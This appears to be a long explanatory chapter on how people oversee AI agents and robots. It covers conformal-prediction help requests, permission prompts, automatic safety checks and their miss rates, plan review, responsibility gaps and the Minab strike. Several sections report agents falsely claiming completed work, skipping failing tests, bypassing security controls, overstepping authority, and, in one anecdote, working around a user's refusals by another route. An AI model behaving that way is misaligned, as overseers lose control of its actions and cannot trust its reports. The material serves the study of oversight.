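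Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. They called their system KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, but not ask about every instruction.

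Suppose the developers want the right action to stay among the robot's options in at least 90% of tasks, and have 99 example tasks for calibration.

1. For each example, the language model lists several possible actions, and a person marks the right one. The list always includes "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each action a confidence between 0 and 1. The error score for the example is 1 minus the confidence in the right action. If the model gave the right action 0.8, the score is 0.2.
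3. The developers sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. When a new task arrives, the robot scores every possible action in the same way and keeps those that score 0.7 or less, which means those with a confidence of at least 0.3.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, or none, it asks a person.

With the two bowls, the model might give 0.5 to the plastic one, 0.4 to the metal one and very little to anything else. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 0.9, and the robot would have gone ahead.

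With *N* calibration tasks and an error target *ε*, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

With the 90th score as the threshold, the right action passes at least 90% of the time if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 examples. Nothing then distinguishes the new task from the examples, so its error score for the right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 tasks. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold.

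The argument doesn't depend on the model's inner workings or assume that its confidence is accurate. A model with useless confidence figures would let many actions pass and keep requesting input. This is an unusually strong assurance for a black box, and it doesn't require an explanation of the model's behavior.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With any one set of 99 tasks, the true rate could easily be three percentage points below that. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and tightened the threshold slightly so that their target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

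The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks and acts alone in the other 40. If the right action is missing from the options in ten tasks, all ten could be among those 40. The guarantee would still hold even though the robot was wrong in a quarter of the tasks it did alone.

An average can hide errors on rare cases in the same way. If the mountain search used this method on its frames, the network could be wrong about the few that show the walker and still meet its target, so the developers would have to calibrate separately on frames that show people.

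The guarantee holds only for new tasks that resemble the calibration tasks, so examples from tidy kitchens give no guarantee in a workshop. The robot will not necessarily ask more often in unfamiliar conditions, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers about unfamiliar things.

A stricter target makes the robot ask more questions. With 99 examples, a 5% target uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, so more actions pass and the robot more often has to choose between several. A 1% target uses the largest score, and anything stricter needs more examples. For one error in 1,000 tasks, the developers would need at least 999 examples, each with a right answer marked by a person. They could not build a calibration set for work like the expansion plan, where nobody can say which past recommendations were right.

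Finally, the guarantee about completed tasks assumes that people answer correctly. They sometimes don't, as when a remote assistant's wrong information led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. An operator who has been busy with something else may see two bowls on a screen and pick one without asking the cook.

### Robots that asked for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots that handled objects. Some instructions were ambiguous about a position or a number, and others about a person's preferences or what a pronoun referred to. The robots reached the success rates the researchers had set and needed 10% to 24% less help than they did with the comparison methods.

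Many of these tasks took several steps, which the basic method does not cover. A robot that was right 90% of the time at each of ten independent steps would complete the whole task only about 35% of the time. The steps also affect one another, since each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each calibration task as one sequence and scored it by the step where the model had least confidence in the right action. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

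The experiments date from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since. The method does not depend on a particular model, but a new model needs a new threshold. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended the method to teams of robots, and *ENCP* (2026) extended it to robots that navigate using a camera and directions in ordinary language.

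*CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the number of questions. Its robot follows the same rule, acting when one action remains and otherwise asking, but the researchers first train the language model further so that it leaves fewer actions to choose between. They report substantially fewer requests for help than with other training methods. This matters for fan-out because if each of ten robots asks a 30-second question every five minutes, the questions take up all of the operator's time, and halving their number frees half of it.

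### Evidence from outside the machine

Requests for help can save an operator the most attention, because if the machine has a sound rule for when to ask, the operator has nothing to read between requests. To rely on these requests, the operator needs calibration tasks from the current kind of work, and someone has to collect new ones when the work changes. The operator should also check a random sample of the actions the machine took without asking, since the errors may be concentrated there.

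Written reasoning can help an operator choose what to check, especially if a monitoring program reads it first. How much an operator can conclude from the absence of a warning sign in the reasoning depends on the model. Developers or outside testers can measure this by planting hints and opportunities for shortcuts and counting how many go unmentioned, and they should repeat the test for every new version. Operators also need to know whether training penalised the reasoning, which only the developer can tell them. Operators without this information still have good reason to look closer when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, but they have little reason to skip a check just because it mentions none.

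An agent's report that its work is complete does little to reduce supervision until someone checks it against a log the agent cannot edit or tests the result. If the agent instead reports a gap, the user can immediately send it back to the files it names. Users who want more reports of gaps should avoid treating them as failures, since developers may train the next model on the work users approve.

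## Approving an agent's steps, its plans or its finished work

Users who don't want to rely on an agent's account of its work can check the work themselves. Most evidence on when to check comes from coding agents, which write and change software.

A coding agent works in a loop. The user types a request, such as "remove the duplicate customers from these files". A program called a harness sends the request to a language model, along with a list of tools the model can use. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the files in a folder or run a script. The harness carries out the command, adds the output to the model's input and runs the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message instead of another command.

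The user can check the agent's work at three points. The harness can pause before a command to ask for permission. The agent can write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Or the user can inspect the result, often as a "diff", which shows the old and new versions of each changed line side by side. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that needs approval for every command stays at level 5, while one that needs approval only for its plan works at level 7 once it has started.

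### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt is well timed to prevent harm because it appears before the command runs, but it often gives the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which is much less informative than a diff or a plan. Technical users can often judge such a command, but others typically can't.

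Even programmers may be unable to tell what a command will do. A prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that missing or poorly informed user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

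Some approval prompts also include a description of the command, written by the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a dangerous command can therefore come with a reassuring description. It recommends that the harness show its own warning first, in a separate row, so that the user doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is about to do.

Reading prompts is also tiring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that agents stop saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, since people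 tend to overrate their own diligence.

Engineers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue." Salerno and colleagues warn that it can make past approvals a poor guide for products that learn from them. A user who has clicked "allow" 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the agent to take the 41st action without asking.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's popular coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

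Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people catch the harmful ones. The testers knew they would be evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. An automatic check, also a learned system, judged the same commands.

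| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

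Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why people missed five out of six dangerous commands before they were tired. Showing fewer prompts may therefore help less than hoped, unless the remaining prompts also make the danger easier to see.

Using the testers as well as the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

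These results call for caution, partly because the company sells the product and published the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and developers protecting their own work might pay more attention. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably miss subtler ones more often. The true figure for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%, though only a very large error would close the gap with 89%.

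The test also helps to interpret the 3% of prompts that users reject. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate would stop one in about 7,400 prompts. The same user would reject about 220 of those prompts, nearly all for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. The prompts may be more useful for steering an agent than for catching its dangerous actions.

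### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. In some, users approved actions manually, while in others, run in "auto mode", the check reviewed actions instead. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions studied and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

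These percentages cover only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Comparing harm across all sessions would require knowing how often the systems flag each kind, which the company did not report. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, the percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. If the flagging rates were reversed, manual approval would look far worse than it does in the published figures.

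Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the result of the controlled test but adds little evidence for it.

### Handing the approvals to another black box

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. Broadly, its check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the harness goes back to showing permission prompts.

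The user understands the check's inner workings no better than those of the agent it supervises, so the case for it has to rest on its record, which is good but uneven. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, later tested the check with synthetic examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

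Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some work does not necessarily include permission to erase its history. The user can judge better than any check what the request was meant to cover.

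The company recommends auto mode mainly as an improvement on careless approval or no approval at all. It says the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high, and advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sensible, but the 1,053 testers showed that people clicking through prompts rarely review them carefully.

Users could instead write rules in advance about what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules people wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

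### Reviewing the plan

A plan takes less time to read than hundreds of commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that users do read plans. But a rejected plan does not necessarily contain an error. The user may have changed their mind, left something out of the request or preferred another method.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by reviewing its plans, its steps or both. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent reached it, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

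| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Approve the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip planning | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
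| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the results for some individual tasks do. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and editing it did harm. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. People could correct this only while the agent was working.

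Participants were poor at recognising bad plans. Between 75% and 97% of them judged a sound plan correctly, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% did so when the plan was flawed. They trusted most plans, and being able to edit a plan didn't make them better at judging it. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one wrote. Taking part in the planning or the steps also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

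He and colleagues conclude that involving users in the steps brought more consistent benefits than involving them in the plan. This seems to conflict with the results for permission prompts, but participants in He and colleagues' study had far fewer steps to approve, saw each as a readable action instead of a raw command, and could correct it rather than just allow or refuse it.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. About a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still went wrong, but a current agent would make far fewer such mistakes. The finding about people's trust in tidy, plausible plans is less likely to be out of date, since newer models write more convincing plans.

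The participants were also working on somebody else's tasks. Developers who ask for a change to their own software know things about the project that the agent doesn't, so they can see at once if a plan would rebuild something that already exists. Reviewing a plan is probably a good way to discover that the agent has misunderstood the request, but it probably won't reveal many technical mistakes in an approach that looks reasonable.

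### Delegation regret

Some actions matter to users even when the agent performs them well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. Students then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent with the task and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

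| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it but still expected a chance to look at it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. A milder form appeared when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it.

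This reaction depended on more than high stakes. The email had already reached another person and nobody could take it back. A student could also lose marks by handing in the wrong version of an assignment, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before doing anything.

The study can't establish which of these differences mattered most, because every student did the tasks in the same order and the email task differed from the others in several ways. Students also rated the email as the least successful, at 3.70, which could account for some of the lost trust. The result also depends on a version of OpenClaw that sends messages without a preview. Still, the demand for approval was far higher for the email than for anything else, even though the students knew it went to a test account.

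People may want one thing when they think about a risky action and do another when they are busy. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed 73 students who managed posts and user accounts on a website. Fifty of them could either click through the pages themselves or tell an assistant what to do. They sent the assistant about as many messages for deleting records as for reading them, 0.39 per task, which suggests that they did not hold back on riskier work. The differences between types of task were not statistically significant, whereas differences between people accounted for about half of the variation.

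Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive. A count of messages doesn't measure whether students worded a deletion more carefully or checked it afterwards, and the students weren't working with their own records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. Until somebody tests this with people's own data, designers would be unwise to count on users to hold back from delegating risky actions. Dizon and colleagues recommend that actions taken through the agent have previews, confirmations and ways to undo them that are at least as strong as those on the ordinary pages.

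### The failures that users find hardest to notice

Reviewing finished work catches only failures that leave a visible trace. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases where an agent did a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Share of cases | Example |
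|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious step without asking |
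| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent answers every criticism with flattery |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | The agent skips a failing test so that the rest pass |

Departures from the expected course of the work, including from plans that users had approved, made up 11.5% of all cases. Approving a plan therefore does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. False reports of work done, which researchers have also measured in controlled tests, made up 10.3%.

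The shares measure complaints rather than how often agents fail, because most of the posts came from communities interested in coding and nobody can post about a failure they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Users rated bypassing a security control among the most serious types and the hardest to notice, and rated flattery as easy to notice and not very harmful.

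These are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not, and few had knowingly experienced the worst ones. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. But some of the others may have experienced these failures without noticing, as one would expect if the failures are hard to see.

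If the pattern is real, users can't rely on the problems they have seen to judge how closely to supervise an agent. Someone who has spent months correcting an agent's flattery and wasted effort has learned mostly about its least serious failures.

### Where to spend a person's attention

None of these studies compared all three points on the same work with a current agent. Together, though, they suggest that people should give routine commands little attention and focus more on the plan, irreversible actions, and evidence about the result that doesn't come from the agent.

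For the customer files, the user could start by giving the agent a copy to work on. A mistaken command could then do little harm, so the agent would not need permission for each command. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The copy must be isolated, because an agent with access to the whole workspace may change more than the user intended. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had also changed others.

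The user would then check the plan against what only they know. If the plan treats everyone who shares an email address as a duplicate, the user might remember that some married couples share one. Because people trust plausible plans too easily, the user could also ask for a trial run on 20 entries. A wrongly merged couple is easier to spot than a flaw in the rule. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest previews of the whole task for consequential or loosely specified work.

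The agent should stop for approval before it replaces the live files or writes to a customer. The prompt should show more than the command. It should include the entries that will disappear or the text of the message, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The user is more likely to read the prompt properly if it is one of only two or three in the whole job. No study has yet shown how many more problems people catch with prompts like this.

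A refusal also has to make clear whether the user is forbidding one command or the whole approach. With only a "deny" button, a user can't specify whether they mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password." One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals an agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits.

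An operator may need to check a long task partway through, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. The best time for these checks is when the work departs from the plan. Mittal and colleagues propose that agents group their actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in order, which would make such departures easier to see.

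Users say they already pay the most attention to finished work. In the survey, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand. But this review is the easiest to skip, because the work looks complete and a deadline may be close. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver, he would ship the code without reading any of it, as long as it worked when he tested it. For the customer files, a script could compare the old and new versions and list every entry that changed outside the approved plan, so the user would have little to read even on a busy day.

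## What responsibility and the law require a person to understand

If an agent merges the wrong customer records, the company will want an explanation from the user who approved the plan. Whether it can fairly blame that user is a separate question from whether the user's checks made a good result likely. Running an untested agent on the only copy of the files is reckless even if nothing goes wrong. But if the user tested the agent first, kept a backup and reviewed the changes, they may be blameless for harm caused by a fault that nobody could have expected.

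### The argument from control and foresight

Philosophers worry that learned machines will do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame, and call this a responsibility gap. The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. An opaque system that works alone weakens both, because its operator can neither predict what it will do nor tell when to step in.
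3. So either someone must understand the system better, or responsibility must rest elsewhere, for example with the company that sells it.

Blame depends on what a person knew, but some kinds of responsibility do not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link. A law could make a company compensate everyone its robots injure without implying that anyone there did wrong, but that liability alone wouldn't justify sending an engineer to prison.

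People can also be to blame for harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive safely, but they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Similarly, an operator who launches the search aircraft into mist without asking whether anyone has tested the image network in mist is responsible for the launch, even if they can't prevent the harm afterwards.

The second step is too strong, because people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular case. The search operator can know from test results that the network misses some people, even without knowing that it will miss a grey jacket. An operator who calls off the ground search because the network found nobody is to blame if the walker dies, even though no one can interpret the network's weights. The network's opacity is an excuse only for failures that no reasonable test or warning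 would have suggested.

Operators can also lose control of a fully readable system, as the pilots of the 737 MAX did. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 750 metres in that time. Understanding the car's software wouldn't help a driver who had five seconds to react.

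### Managers and their staff

One reply to the argument is that managers are already responsible for people whose thoughts they can't read. A head nurse has to know her nurses' qualifications, who is new to the ward and which cases need a doctor. If she leaves a trainee alone in intensive care, she is to blame for what follows, whether or not she understands how the trainee thinks. By that standard, an operator needs to know a machine's limits and track record but not its inner workings.

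This is a good reply to anyone who demands interpretability, but it doesn't remove the responsibility gap. If an experienced nurse steals morphine despite sensible precautions, the nurse is to blame, not the manager. If a learned machine does something equally unexpected, there may be nobody to blame, because a machine cannot take blame.

Managers also know much about how their staff will behave because the staff are human. A manager who tells a nurse to free up beds can expect that the nurse will not send dying patients home. The operator of a machine lacks that background knowledge and has to rely on tests and restrictions instead, and so needs more evidence about the machine's behaviour than a manager needs about a person's. Some harms will still be nobody's fault, and in those cases the law can only decide who pays.

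### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought this principle was too vague for engineers to design for, and proposed two conditions that a system must meet.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. To make this precise, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If a soldier uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target, the method tracks the truth only if it would report children if they were there and none if they weren't. A single correct answer doesn't prove this, because it could be luck. An image network that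 finds the walker by detecting an orange jacket fails the test. If the jacket were grey, the reason to rescue the walker would be just as strong, but the network would no longer respond.

No machine would pass the test in every imaginable case, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold of reliability. Engineers can also make the test easier to pass by changing the machine's surroundings, for instance by giving driverless cars their own lanes, separate from cyclists.

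The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for it. Suppose the search network's programmers know that it fails in mist but assume that the rescuers will allow for this, while the rescuers accept responsibility for the search but believe that the network works in mist. Together they have the necessary understanding, but no single person has both parts, so the system fails the condition.

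To show how much a commander would have to understand, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general should consider:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
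- whether staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators are trained

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can answer these questions just because a procedure tells them to. But a general could answer all of them using good tests and expert advice, without following a neural network's calculations.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system's use right. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may be in full control of it, and is culpable for that reason. The conditions are also abstract. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a practical check in which the people around an agent are interviewed and asked, among other things, when they think it needs human approval. The paper treats inconsistent answers as evidence that they do not share an understanding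 of who is responsible. For weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene, *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", which commanders would prepare before deployment. These would be a legal use of displaced transparency, since they would also help establish who was responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of what Elish calls "the nearest human operator".

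A newspaper column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also found that Uber had done too little to guard against inattention, which is predictable when one person has to watch a machine that seldom needs help. Even when an operator deserves blame, blaming only the operator can let others off too lightly.

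*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists four things a person needs before an organisation can fairly hold them responsible: authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change what is happening, and time to intervene. If any of these is missing, the organisation has assigned responsibility based on "proximity rather than control". It can either move responsibility to whoever has these powers or give them to the person it holds responsible.

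A permission prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone. After an accident, a company can point to the record of the user's click. But most people in Anthropic's test approved even clearly dangerous commands. Approval is good evidence of responsibility only if the prompt gave the user enough information to refuse for the right reason.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 13 covers what the provider, usually the developer, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The table applies the main duties to a program that ranks job applicants.

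| Duty | Example | Knowledge of inner workings? |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 13: state the purpose, the expected accuracy and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | Rankings are less accurate for people who trained abroad | No |
| Art. 13: state known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | The program may disadvantage people with gaps in employment | No |
| Art. 13: where applicable, describe what the system can offer to help explain its output | It can list the qualifications that raised a score | Some, if the system can provide it |
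| Art. 14: enable overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to spot anomalies | A recruiter notices that every nurse is suddenly at the bottom | No |
| Art. 14: enable them to interpret the output correctly | A score of 0.7 is not a 70% chance of doing the job well | Usually not |
| Art. 14: enable them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The recruiter reads some low-ranked applications | No |
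| Art. 14: enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter interviews someone with a low rank | No |
| Art. 14: enable them to intervene or stop the system safely | The recruiter halts the program and ranks by hand | No |

The two articles therefore mainly require knowledge of limits and signs of failure. The duty to make output interpretable is ambiguous, because "interpret" could mean knowing what a score stands for or why an applicant received it. But the Act requires explanatory features only where applicable, and it does not ban opaque models from high-risk uses. Deployers must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which makes it harder to appoint someone merely to take the blame.

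Article 13 is weakest against the most troublesome faults in learned systems, those the provider does not know about and could not foresee, because the provider cannot disclose them. The makers of the search network, for example, did not know that it relied on orange jackets. Other parts of the Act require providers to test their systems and examine their data, which may uncover such a fault. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but a recruiter who understands over-reliance may still accept the ranking without checking it when tired or rushed.

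These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, an agent that only removes duplicate customer entries would probably not count as high-risk.

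### The Minab school strike

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it would not bind US forces in Iran in any case. But the Minab strike raises the same questions about what people knew and what they could stop.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software used to combine intelligence and plan strikes.

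Press reports broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since some time between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target.

The reports differ about why nobody caught the error. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the site had probably been on such a list since before the war, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the change. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according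 to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the sources said officials ignored them for "expediency".

In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes of the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter that relayed the story, overstated it in the headline, since AI was only one of several causes listed and the Pentagon had published nothing. Former officials quoted by O'Connor, speaking of the war as a whole, say the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

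Even if the former officials are right, AI could still have contributed to the strike while working exactly as designed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

Investigators submitted their findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Egypt Independent. The published reports do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed one that was already listed. They also do not establish whether anyone requested a closer comparison of the satellite images, or who decided to ignore the warnings.

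Who is to blame depends on those answers. If CNN's sources are right, the officials who ignored the warnings had both foresight and control, and there is no responsibility gap. If the warnings never reached the final reviewers, blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone. Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They may also have had little time. If ten people had split 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. Responsibility would then lie with those who set the pace, cut the staff or left the database uncorrected.

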